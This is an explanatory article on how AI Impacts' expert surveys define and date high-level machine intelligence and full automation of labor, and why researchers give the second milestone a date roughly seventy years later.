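# Human-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor as AI milestones

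## What the two milestones say and what follows from each

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are two milestones in AI forecasting. Each marks a point at which machines outperform people at all work. HLMI, which many writers expand as "human-level machine intelligence", concerns tasks, and FAOL concerns occupations. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, popularized both terms through its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which it asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues when they expect various advances. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, it ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. Some respondents get the question about tasks and others the question about occupations. In 2023, the dates given for FAOL were about 70 years later than those for HLMI, although the definitions look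 nearly alike.

### The wording, clause by clause

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal report by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, gives both definitions in full. HLMI is reached once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For FAOL, an occupation counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor is reached when this holds for all occupations, so that for any one of them "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". Each definition comes with instructions to ignore aspects of the work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as acceptance on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

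Under both definitions, respondents are to consider feasibility, not adoption, so reaching FAOL as surveyed would not mean that jobs had disappeared. Feasibility means that machines able to do the work could be built, whether or not anyone uses them. Adoption means their use in real workplaces. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes the reminder to consider feasibility once in the block on HLMI and repeats it partway through the block on occupations.

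Readers can still easily take FAOL for a forecast of a world without jobs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, quotes only the core of each definition in its main text. Its abstract gives the FAOL result as a date for "automating all human jobs", though its supplement describes the occupation questions as being about when automation becomes feasible. The glossary on the web page for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also omits the instruction, so only the words "could be built" convey the distinction. The 2023 survey also asked respondents to rate their concern about scenarios in which "near-full automation of labor" leaves most people economically powerless or makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives. Despite the similar phrase, those scenarios make sense only if machines have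 actually taken over the work.

"Unaided" excludes teams of people and machines. A translator who corrects machine drafts may work three times as fast, and the agency may need fewer translators, but the machine is not yet doing the job alone. Most evidence about AI at work today concerns aided use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively use AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. A firm can use AI as a tool without automating any occupation, so this kind of usage rate measures neither milestone.

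The wording doesn't specify whether the human competitor may use tools. Beating a translator who has the best available software is harder than beating one who has only a dictionary. If the human may use such software, the milestone requires that a person add nothing worth paying for, even with a machine's help.

The word "every" allows no exceptions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that more than half of the staff of the AI company Anthropic think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the work they do now. Among US workers the share is 5%. If AI reached exactly 80%, the Anthropic staff's occupations would still fail the test, because no machine could do the remaining fifth. Older surveys used less demanding definitions. In 2017 Grace and colleagues based their definition of HLMI on one from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom,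 under which a machine need only "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They changed most professions to every task and equal performance to better performance, and they added the condition on cost. They noted that forecasts under the older wording should come out earlier, other things being equal.

"Better and more cheaply" also requires a machine to meet both conditions. A robot that lays bricks more neatly than a bricklayer but costs twice as much does not qualify, nor does a chatbot that answers customers for pennies but gets the answers wrong. Elsewhere in the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts set a looser test. It asked about machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" and explained this as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a low enough price would be sufficient. Neither milestone specifies which human workers the machine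 has to beat. AI Impacts did specify this for some single tasks, comparing the laundry-folding robot with the median clothing store employee and the running robot with the fastest human runners. The cost comparison also depends on wages, which may change as machines spread.

The human-advantage exclusion covers aspects of a job in which a machine falls short only because it is not a person. For example, a machine might weigh evidence better than any juror and still be unacceptable on a jury. The exclusion leaves the rest of the job in the comparison, though it is debatable how much of a nurse's or a priest's work it removes. An occupation can therefore count as fully automatable even if the public still insists that a person do it.

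The surveys give an exact test of feasibility only for the narrower tasks on their list, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model. Such a task is feasible if one of the best-funded labs "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". AI Impacts gave no such test for HLMI or FAOL, and the two questions are worded slightly differently. Respondents gave dates for HLMI "existing", whereas FAOL requires only machines that "could be built". Taken literally, this makes FAOL the easier milestone, since nobody has to have built the machines.

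Forecasters still use definitions of this type for single occupations. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) has a counterpart for research, which is met roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both tests depend on what a company would prefer, so an AI can pass them before anyone loses a job. They also settle the question about tools, since the human team has no AI. That makes them weaker than the harder reading of "fully automatable", because a company might prefer machines alone to people alone and still get its best results from the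 two together.

### Three claims and their implications

Three claims need separating:

- **T**: machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is HLMI.
- **O**: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is FAOL.
- **A**: machines do the work of every occupation, and nobody holds a paid job in any of them. This is actual full automation.

T and O are about feasibility, and A is about what has happened.

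Whether T implies O depends on what counts as a task. An occupation consists of many tasks and the responsibility for coordinating them. For example, machines might one day read a surgeon's scans, make the incision, close the wound and write the notes, each better and more cheaply than a person. The surgeon also decides whether to operate, changes the plan when the bleeding does not stop, and follows the patient through weeks of recovery. If running the whole job counts as a task, then machines that can do every task can do that too, and O follows. If only pieces of work with clear boundaries count as tasks, someone can consistently accept T and deny O by holding that machines can do all the pieces but cannot yet coordinate them.

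The survey's wording tends to support the broad reading. The definition of FAOL refers to an occupation as "the task", and the example tasks range from folding laundry to researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper, which takes months of connected work. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reason in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their preprint on the 2023 survey, that occupations are naturally either complex tasks or made up of tasks, so HLMI seems to imply FAOL or at least to suggest that it is close. They add that the relationship between tasks and occupations is "debatable", and many people would indeed not describe being a surgeon as a task.

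The reverse implication fails because some tasks belong to no paid job. For example, the survey's list includes playing a randomly selected computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of play, which hardly anyone does for a living. Machines could automate every occupation and still fail at this task, in which case O would be true and T false. The definition of HLMI compares machines with "human workers", so "every task" could mean only every task workers do. This reading narrows the gap between O and T but doesn't close it, because an occupation consists of many tasks, and a machine can be better at the occupation overall while being worse at one of them. Translation could be automatable as an occupation because a machine is faster and cheaper over a year's work, even if the machine remained worse than a human at translating puns.

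A rule about dates follows. Let fᵢ be the year in which occupation i becomes automatable, and let gₖ be the year in which task k becomes feasible on the same standard. A universal claim has to wait for its slowest case, so:

- HLMI arrives at max gₖ, taken over all tasks.
- FAOL arrives at max fᵢ, taken over all occupations.

On the broad reading, every occupation is also a task. HLMI therefore requires every occupation, along with every other task, to be feasible for machines, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. The two dates coincide if the last task to become feasible is an occupation.

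Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, takes a simpler line. He treats the two questions as two framings of one question, holds that in principle they should receive the same forecast, and pools the answers into a single estimate. The definitions support something weaker than that, an ordering with equality as a special case. But the ordering is enough to make the survey results strange, since the researchers who answered about occupations gave much later dates than those who answered about tasks. No single respondent need have contradicted themselves, because each answered only one of the questions. (The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question did not, so a strict comparison would need the same assumption on both sides.)

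Few readers of the research literature encounter the puzzle. Adamczewski looked through 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

The step from O to A fails for more familiar reasons. A legislature can require a licensed person to sign off on the work. Customers can keep paying for a human singing teacher when a better and cheaper machine is available. Even without these obstacles, firms take time to buy machines, reorganize around them and let people go. The adoption lag is the time between the date a job becomes automatable and the date machines actually take it over. Competition shortens this lag in competitive markets, because a firm whose managers need a week for a decision that a rival's machines make in a second may not survive. The argument has much less force in a courtroom or a public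 hospital, and it doesn't show that O logically implies A in any setting.

A does not imply O either, though this is less obvious. Companies sometimes replace people with machines that are cheaper but worse. A company might replace a receptionist with a telephone menu, even if every caller preferred the receptionist, because the saving outweighs the annoyance. If all employers did the same, the whole occupation would be automated without machines meeting the standard of "better and more cheaply". A government could also require a safer machine that costs more than the worker it replaces. So all labor could in principle be automated without FAOL, as the survey defines it, having been reached.

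An occupation can also disappear without being automated. The work of fitting knights with plate armor disappeared because people stopped wanting plate armor. A count of vanished occupations therefore overstates progress toward full automation of labor, because it includes work that nobody needs any more.

Two choices about how to read A change it more than any of this. One is whether the list of occupations is fixed. In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked about four "present-day occupations" (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then about an "existing human occupation" likely to be among the last to become automatable. But the definition of FAOL refers to "all occupations" and gives no date for the list. If the list is fixed today, A is compatible with full employment, because machines could do every existing job while everybody works in jobs invented later.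 If the list is open, each new occupation postpones A until machines have taken it over too. The choice also matters for O, though less if T already holds on the broad reading, because machines that can do every task can do a new job as soon as it is invented.

The other choice is how many remaining workers to allow. On a strict reading, A is false as long as one blacksmith is paid to work at an open-air museum. Few people who worry about a world without work have such a strict standard in mind, and the survey's own scenarios refer to "near-full" automation. A forecast of A needs a threshold, such as 99%, and a definition of what the percentage counts. Ninety-nine percent of job titles and 99% of workers are very different amounts of work, because some titles cover millions of people and others a few hundred.

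### When each milestone arrives

The lag can be added to the rule about dates. If occupation i becomes automatable in year fᵢ and machines take it over lᵢ years later, then:

- FAOL arrives at max fᵢ.
- Actual full automation arrives at max (fᵢ + lᵢ).

An economy with three occupations is enough to show how the two dates come apart. All the figures below are invented.

| Occupation | Becomes automatable | Adoption lag | Machines take over |
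|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 2028 | 10 years | 2038 |
| Electrician | 2040 | 15 years | 2055 |
| Surgeon | 2035 | 40 years | 2075 |

FAOL comes in 2040, when the electrician's job, the last that machines could not do, becomes automatable. Actual full automation comes in 2075, when machines replace the last human workers, who are surgeons. Knowing which occupation delays FAOL therefore does not tell a forecaster which one will delay actual full automation.

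The gap between the two dates is 35 years, which is well above the average lag of about 22 years and doesn't match any single occupation's lag. The gap always lies between the shortest and longest lags, here 10 and 40 years. Every occupation is automatable by the FAOL date, so machines take over all of them by that date plus the longest lag at the latest. The last occupation to become automatable does so on the FAOL date and passes to machines after its own lag, so the gap can't be shorter than that lag. In the example, that is the electrician's 15 years, a tighter lower limit than the shortest lag of 10 years.

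News can change one date without changing the other, so a forecaster who moves both by the same amount after every impressive demonstration is making a mistake. Suppose a breakthrough in robotics makes the electrician's job automatable in 2030 instead of 2040. FAOL moves from 2040 to 2035, when the surgeon's job becomes automatable, and actual full automation stays at 2075. If instead the electrician's job still becomes automatable in 2040, but hospitals and regulators cut the surgeon's lag from 40 years to 10, machines take over surgery in 2045. Actual full automation then moves from 2075 to 2055, when machines take over the electrician's job, and FAOL stays at 2040.

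Allowing exceptions has a similar effect. If surgeons are few enough to count as an allowed exception, near-full automation arrives in 2055, twenty years before full automation without exceptions, with the same technology and laws.

The lags in the table are all positive, which amounts to assuming that machines take over a job only after they can do it better and more cheaply. The telephone menu is a counterexample. If employers replace translators with software in 2026, but software does not meet the survey's standard until 2028, the lag for translators is minus two years. The formula and its limits still hold when lags are negative. If every lag were negative, actual full automation would come before FAOL.

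Forecasts are probabilities, so requiring every occupation to be automatable pushes dates later than intuition suggests. The chance that all occupations are automatable by a given year cannot be higher than the chance for the least likely one. Suppose that translators, electricians and surgeons each have an even chance of being automatable by 2040. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that all three occupations are automatable by then is one in eight. Progress on one job probably helps with the others, which would raise the figure, though never above one half. A consistent forecaster's even-odds year for FAOL cannot come before their even-odds year for the slowest occupation, and it will usually come after. The same holds for actual full automation, though its slowest occupation may be a different one.

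Some lags may never end. A society could permanently allow only people to serve as judges, however good machines become. For that occupation lᵢ is infinite, so max (fᵢ + lᵢ) is also infinite and actual full automation, read strictly, never arrives. The FAOL date is unaffected because it does not include lags.

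## The surveys that asked AI researchers for both dates

On a literal reading of the definitions, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet the AI researchers surveyed in 2016, 2022 and 2023 put FAOL more than sixty years later each time. In 2023 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Both years come from a calculation rather than directly from any respondent's answer, and some steps in that calculation affect the result considerably.

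### How the 2023 survey worked

AI Impacts looked up everyone who had published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal in 2022, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. In October 2023 it invited them to a survey on "the future of AI progress", a description vague enough not to attract people with one particular view, and offered $50 for taking part. 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those whose addresses worked.

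Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents to see who had not replied. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply. The underrepresentation of Asia probably makes the HLMI date slightly later than a representative sample would have given, since respondents who took their first degree there expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the rest.

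AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other and received 1,714 usable forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Random assignment should give the two groups similar views about AI, so a seventy-year difference between their forecasts must come from something about the questions rather than from optimists choosing one of them.

The HLMI group answered its question without any preliminary questions. Before answering its own, the FAOL group estimated when four occupations would become automatable, then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last and estimated a date for that too. In 2023, the occupations they named were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77) and health care (56).

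Half the respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL and within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI (the fixed-years version). The 40 began as a typing error in 2016, and AI Impacts kept it so the surveys would stay comparable.

Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve of probability against time. To join them up, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb toward 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, a shape k and a scale θ. The fit picks the pair that makes this sum of squared errors as small as possible:

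Σⱼ (pⱼ − F(tⱼ; k, θ))²

Here pⱼ is the probability that the respondent attached to a date tⱼ years ahead, and F is the probability on the fitted curve. The aggregate forecast is then the plain average of all n curves:

F̄(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(t)

The published 50% date is the year in which this average crosses one half.

The average is taken over probabilities, not dates. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 50% and 10%, then 2050 is the group's 50% date, although only one of them gave 50%. Averaging dates would give absurd results, because some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. In Adamczewski's table of the raw answers, the mean time to a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years. One "never" in every 128 answers is enough to produce such a mean. Averaging probabilities instead treats a "never"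 as almost no chance of reaching the milestone.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski found some poor fits, including one where the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the curve gave 99.98%. But when he substituted curves that pass exactly through every point, the aggregate barely changed.

### The dates

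The table gives the aggregate forecasts from all three surveys, as Grace and colleagues report them.

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2136 or 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Responses on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 survey is listed with two dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), 2136 and 2138, probably because of rounding. Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper reported a 50% chance of FAOL in 122 years, or by 2138, but rounded this to 120 years in the abstract, which gives 2136. The later journal report has 2136 in its main text and 2138 in its appendix.

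The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates widens as the probability rises. In the 2023 forecasts, the dates are ten years apart at 10% and about 70 years apart at 50%. Adamczewski reran the original method and found that the chance reaches 20% in 2031 for HLMI and 2051 for FAOL, and 80% in 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL, a gap of more than seven centuries. (His rerun puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published one.) The choice of question therefore matters much less to someone preparing for an early arrival than to someone who wants to know when arrival becomes very likely.

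Both 50% dates moved much earlier in the fourteen months between the last two of these surveys, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date had moved by only one year. Grace and colleagues tested the latest change on the fixed-probabilities answers, using averages that leave out extreme values. The FAOL answers came out about 38 years earlier, with a confidence interval of 13 to 62 years, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The FAOL date had moved later between 2016 and 2022, but that change is based on far fewer respondents and could be noise.

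Forecasts also varied widely by where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia put HLMI 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. For FAOL, the figures were 104 and 169 years. The two groups' forecasts for truck driving differed by less than half a year.

AI Impacts has a third way of estimating when AI will reach human level. It asks researchers how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the remaining distance to human-level ability the area covered in that time. If each area keeps its past pace, the median area will reach human level 19 years after the 2023 survey, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because areas of AI research don't cover all the tasks people do. However, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had sped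 up, in which case 19 years is too long.

### Four occupations

In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of automating truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031 and surgery by 2053. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also lists the median raw answers. The second column of the table comes from respondents who got the fixed-probabilities version, and the last two from those who got the fixed-years version.

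| Median answer, 2016 | Years to a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| An occupation among the last | 100 | 0% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

These answers are inconsistent. The median date for FAOL is ten years earlier than the median date for an occupation among the last to become automatable, even though FAOL can't come before that occupation is automatable. This could not have happened if the same people had answered both questions consistently. The HLMI group also expected that machines could do every task ten years before the FAOL group expected that they could do the job of an AI researcher.

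In 2023, the aggregate forecast put the automation of truck driving about 12 years away, around 2035, and retail sales somewhat sooner. The dates for surgeons and AI researchers both fell after 2050, later than the date for HLMI. The slowest of the survey's 39 single tasks was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Grace and colleagues report even odds of that in 27 years, or 2050, which is also later than the HLMI date, although HLMI includes the task. The dates for all four jobs were earlier than in 2022, but only the date for AI researchers was also earlier than in 2016. The dates for truck driving, retail sales and surgery were later than in 2016, even though the HLMI date had become 14 years earlier over the same period.

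### The raw answers

Adamczewski published the 2023 answers as people gave them, before any curve-fitting. The medians are:

| Median answer, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

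The raw answers already show the large gap between the milestones, so the curve-fitting did not create it. Answers also differ between the two versions of each question. The typical researcher asked to name a year gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years, while the typical researcher asked to name a probability gave it an even chance within 40. After curve-fitting, Grace and colleagues get 17 years from the first version and 34 from the second, so asking for a probability instead of a year doubles the estimated wait.

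The same thing happens with single jobs. Researchers asked for the probability that retail sales would be automated by 2043 typically said 50%. Among those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Asking for probabilities at fixed years produced later forecasts in all three surveys. Earlier research on forecasting also found differences between the two formats but doesn't settle which is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

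The aggregate forecast gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, but few respondents thought it that likely so soon. In the raw answers to the fixed-years version, the median chance of FAOL within 20 years, by 2043, was 2%, while the mean was 12% because a minority gave high probabilities. The aggregate's early dates for FAOL mostly reflect that minority's answers, which is also why the 10% dates for the two milestones look so close together.

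### Dates after 2100

Half of the FAOL group could not give estimates for the years after 2073, because the longest period they were asked about was 50 years. Beyond that point, their curves come from the gamma formula.

For example, a respondent who gave the median answer each time would have said 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. The respondent expressed no view on when the probability would reach 50%, so that date depends on the curve fitted to the answers. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 years comes within one percentage point of all three answers and reaches 50% after 158 years, in 2181. A curve with k = 1 can also give 10% at 50 years, but it misses the other two answers by about two percentage points and reaches 50% only after 329 years, in 2352.

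The aggregate moved little when Adamczewski changed the type of curve, so such differences seem to average out over hundreds of people. Some respondents also gave late dates directly. Those with the fixed-probabilities version could name any year, and their median for a 90% chance was 100 years, or 2123. The date of 2116 is thus partly a forecast by researchers and partly an extrapolation from answers that stop at 2073.

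The aggregate FAOL forecast also doesn't represent a typical view. Adamczewski plotted the distribution of probabilities across respondents' individual curves for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give FAOL a very low probability and a few give it a high one. For 2080 and 2100 they form two camps, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average is close to 50% around then because the camps are similar in size, and probably few people in either would give FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. Most respondents are nearly certain of FAOL by 2500, but enough still doubt it to keep the aggregate below 80% until 2843. Opinion on HLMI is more evenly spread and never splits so sharply.

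Part of the split between the camps may reflect which version of the question people saw rather than two schools of thought, because the fixed-years version produces much later forecasts. Adamczewski allows that, if wording moves forecasts this far, the whole range of answers may likewise reflect unstable opinions rather than disagreement among experts.

### One date or two

To merge the answers to the two questions, Adamczewski resamples the smaller FAOL group so that both groups carry equal weight, and takes the median probability in each year instead of the mean. The merged forecast gives a 20% probability by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates than the 50% date, to show the uncertainty.

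Much of the apparent precision comes from using the median. In 2103, the original HLMI curve is a little under 80% and the original FAOL curve is a little under 50%, so a simple average of the two would be below 65%. The merged curve is at 80%, which pooling the questions can't account for by itself. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and his confidence in merging as moderate, so the 55-year window from 2048 to 2103 is much less reliable than it looks.

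His main argument for merging is that people will remember one number, whatever the researchers publish, and that it has nearly always been the earlier one. Of the seven citing works he found that gave a date, six gave the earlier one. He looked only at the first two pages of Google Scholar results, but the press has the same habit. VentureBeat put the HLMI forecast in its headline, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A merged figure would make it harder for writers to pick whichever date suits them, but it does not prevent spin. A post that passed on Adamczewski's analysis is titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*.

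He also argues that because AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ a great deal, it would be consistent to combine HLMI and FAOL too. But the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions ask about the same event, so averaging their answers is sensible when we don't know which is biased. HLMI and FAOL are defined differently, and respondents may have understood them as different events. If they did, 2073 is not a forecast for either. That year also depends on the choice to weight HLMI and FAOL equally.

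Merging the two dates also hides the gap between them, which is the survey's most surprising result. It is better by default to give both dates separately, which takes only one sentence: researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047 when asked about tasks, and of full automation of labor by 2116 when asked about occupations.

### How the dates have aged

Researchers gave these dates in October 2023, so they are not a current forecast. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and announced in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon".

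On Metaculus, a website where the public makes predictions, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. That question's definition matches neither milestone. But this shift and the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 suggest that researchers answering the HLMI question today would name an earlier year than 2047.

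Their answer about FAOL is harder to predict. That date depends on the last occupation to be automated, and forecasts for single jobs don't always move with the HLMI date. For example, the forecast date for surgeons was later in 2023 than in 2016.

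## Why the researchers' two answers differ so much

Nobody has established why researchers date FAOL so much later than HLMI, and Grace and colleagues write that they don't know. As possible reasons, their journal report mentions that the two questions had different instructions and followed different material, and that people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. Their earlier preprint also gave two guesses, based on their experience of testing questions, that the journal version leaves out. Respondents might not think of physical work until they hear "occupation", or they might take FAOL to require adoption.

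The raw answers give a rough estimate of how many people an explanation must affect to account for the whole gap. In Adamczewski's table of the 2023 fixed-years answers, the mean chance of HLMI within 20 years is 34.7%, and the mean chance of FAOL is 12.3%. Because respondents were randomly assigned, the FAOL group would presumably have averaged about 35% if it had seen the HLMI question. Its actual average is about 65% lower. If an explanation makes some people answer zero and leaves the rest unaffected, it has to affect about two-thirds of the group. If it only lowers their answers, it has to affect more.

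### Disruption to science

AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who expect a nuclear war or a political halt to research should therefore give FAOL a later date.

Let d be the chance that a disruption comes first and ends progress for good. If the two milestones are otherwise the same event, then:

P(FAOL by year t) = (1 − d) × P(HLMI by year t, without disruption)

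The probability of a disruption, d, would have to be about 65% within 20 years to reduce 34.7% to 12.3%. For the ten-year answers, 18.3% and 6%, it would have to be 67% within ten years. If the disruption only delayed progress, its probability would have to be even higher.

The researchers' other answers were much less gloomy. Some of them estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. If the mean is right and the catastrophe always comes in time to prevent FAOL, the 50% date for FAOL is the year in which the HLMI curve reaches 58%. That curve passes 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so a straight line between them gives about 2065, and the real date is probably sooner. On these assumptions, the missing instruction explains less than 20 years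 of the 70-year gap. Even this estimate is high, because an AI able to destroy humanity would probably arrive around the same time as HLMI or after it. Wars and pandemics would explain some more of the gap, but the survey has no figures for them.

The explanation also asks a lot of respondents, because nobody who saw only the FAOL question could notice that a sentence was missing.

### Thinking about the hardest job

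Only the FAOL group had just dated four jobs and one likely to be among the last to become automatable. (People in both groups also dated four of the survey's 39 single tasks, so those tasks can't easily explain a difference between the groups.)

If the preceding questions influence answers about FAOL, FAOL dates should move with the dates for the last job to be automated, and they did between 2022 and 2023. In the fixed-probabilities answers, with extreme values left out, Grace and colleagues found that the date for the last job came forward by about 32 years and the date for FAOL by about 38. The date for HLMI came forward by 12 years, and the date for truck driving hardly changed. Respondents may have reused the number they had just typed, or they may have reasoned correctly that FAOL can't arrive before the last job is automated.

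The median forecasts in 2016 were 40 years for HLMI, 50 for the job of AI researcher, 100 for the last job and 90 for FAOL. The forecast for AI researchers is ten years later than the one for HLMI, which leaves 40 of the 50 years between HLMI and FAOL. Those 40 years appear only when respondents consider the last job, so thinking about the hardest job could account for most of the gap, although the sample was small and the medians come from different people.

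### The arithmetic of "every"

Listing individual jobs can give researchers a good reason to predict a later date for automating all of them. Suppose there are twenty jobs, and each has a 90% chance of being automatable by 2050. The chance that all twenty are automatable by then is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, if the outcomes are independent, but 90% if all the jobs become automatable at the same time. For the chance of all twenty to reach 50%, each job needs about a 97% chance in the first case but only a 50% chance in the second, which could happen decades earlier.

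The right answer depends on how automation comes about. Let g be the chance that by 2050 someone can build one general system that does all the jobs. If nobody can, let q be the chance that a specialized machine could do any given job, independently of the others. Then:

- The chance for a single job is g + (1 − g)q.
- The chance for all twenty is g + (1 − g)q²⁰.

If a general system that can do every job has an 80% chance of arriving (g), and each job otherwise has an independent 50% chance of being automated (q), then each job has a 90% chance overall and all twenty together have 80%. With g at 50% and q at 80%, each job still has a 90% chance, but all twenty together have only 51%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about every job and differ by almost 30 percentage points about the whole list. Thinking through examples gives a forecaster who expects engineers to automate one job at a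 time a strong reason to move the FAOL date, but gives little reason to one who expects a general system.

Recent evidence favors at least some shared movement across tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI improves in sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks or gradually across many, and found little sign of jumps. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

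If progress is that broad, 12% is much too low for the twenty jobs, but 90% isn't necessarily right. Mertens and colleagues studied only text-based work. They project 88% to 97% success on most such tasks by 2030, but at "minimally sufficient quality", which is a lower bar than beating human workers. Even if all jobs depend on the same general progress, the most demanding one may need much more of it than the rest.

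None of this justifies predicting a later date for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because the HLMI definition also includes the word "every". The arithmetic can explain the gap only if the researchers asked about HLMI didn't take it into account.

### What listing does to people's estimates

People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between two bets. Most preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting it back each time, than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. The first bet has a 48% chance of winning and the second has a 50% chance, so they chose the worse bet. The usual interpretation is that people start from the 90%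 and don't adjust far enough. A researcher would make the same mistake by estimating when a typical task will be automated and adding only a few years to get a date for every task.

Listing specific cases also changes estimates. For *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Naming the parts brings to mind possibilities that people overlook when given only the general category. In the FAOL questions, those possibilities include jobs that machines may be unable to do, any of which would keep the milestone from being reached.

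Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found a closer parallel because they studied time estimates. In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), people who first listed the parts of a chore, such as their holiday shopping, expected it to take longer than people who didn't.

The choice of examples also matters. Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* (2004) that naming unusual examples can lower the estimate for the whole category. Naming truck drivers and retail salespeople, whom the researchers expected machines to match fairly soon, may even have made the FAOL forecasts earlier, countering the effect of naming surgeons and AI researchers.

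These experiments support the direction of the effect but not its size. The students' estimates rose by about a quarter, while the researchers' estimated wait for FAOL is almost four times their estimated wait for HLMI. But question wording can have much larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included example odds of unlikely events. They add that AI researchers may be less susceptible to such effects because of their expertise and training in numbers.

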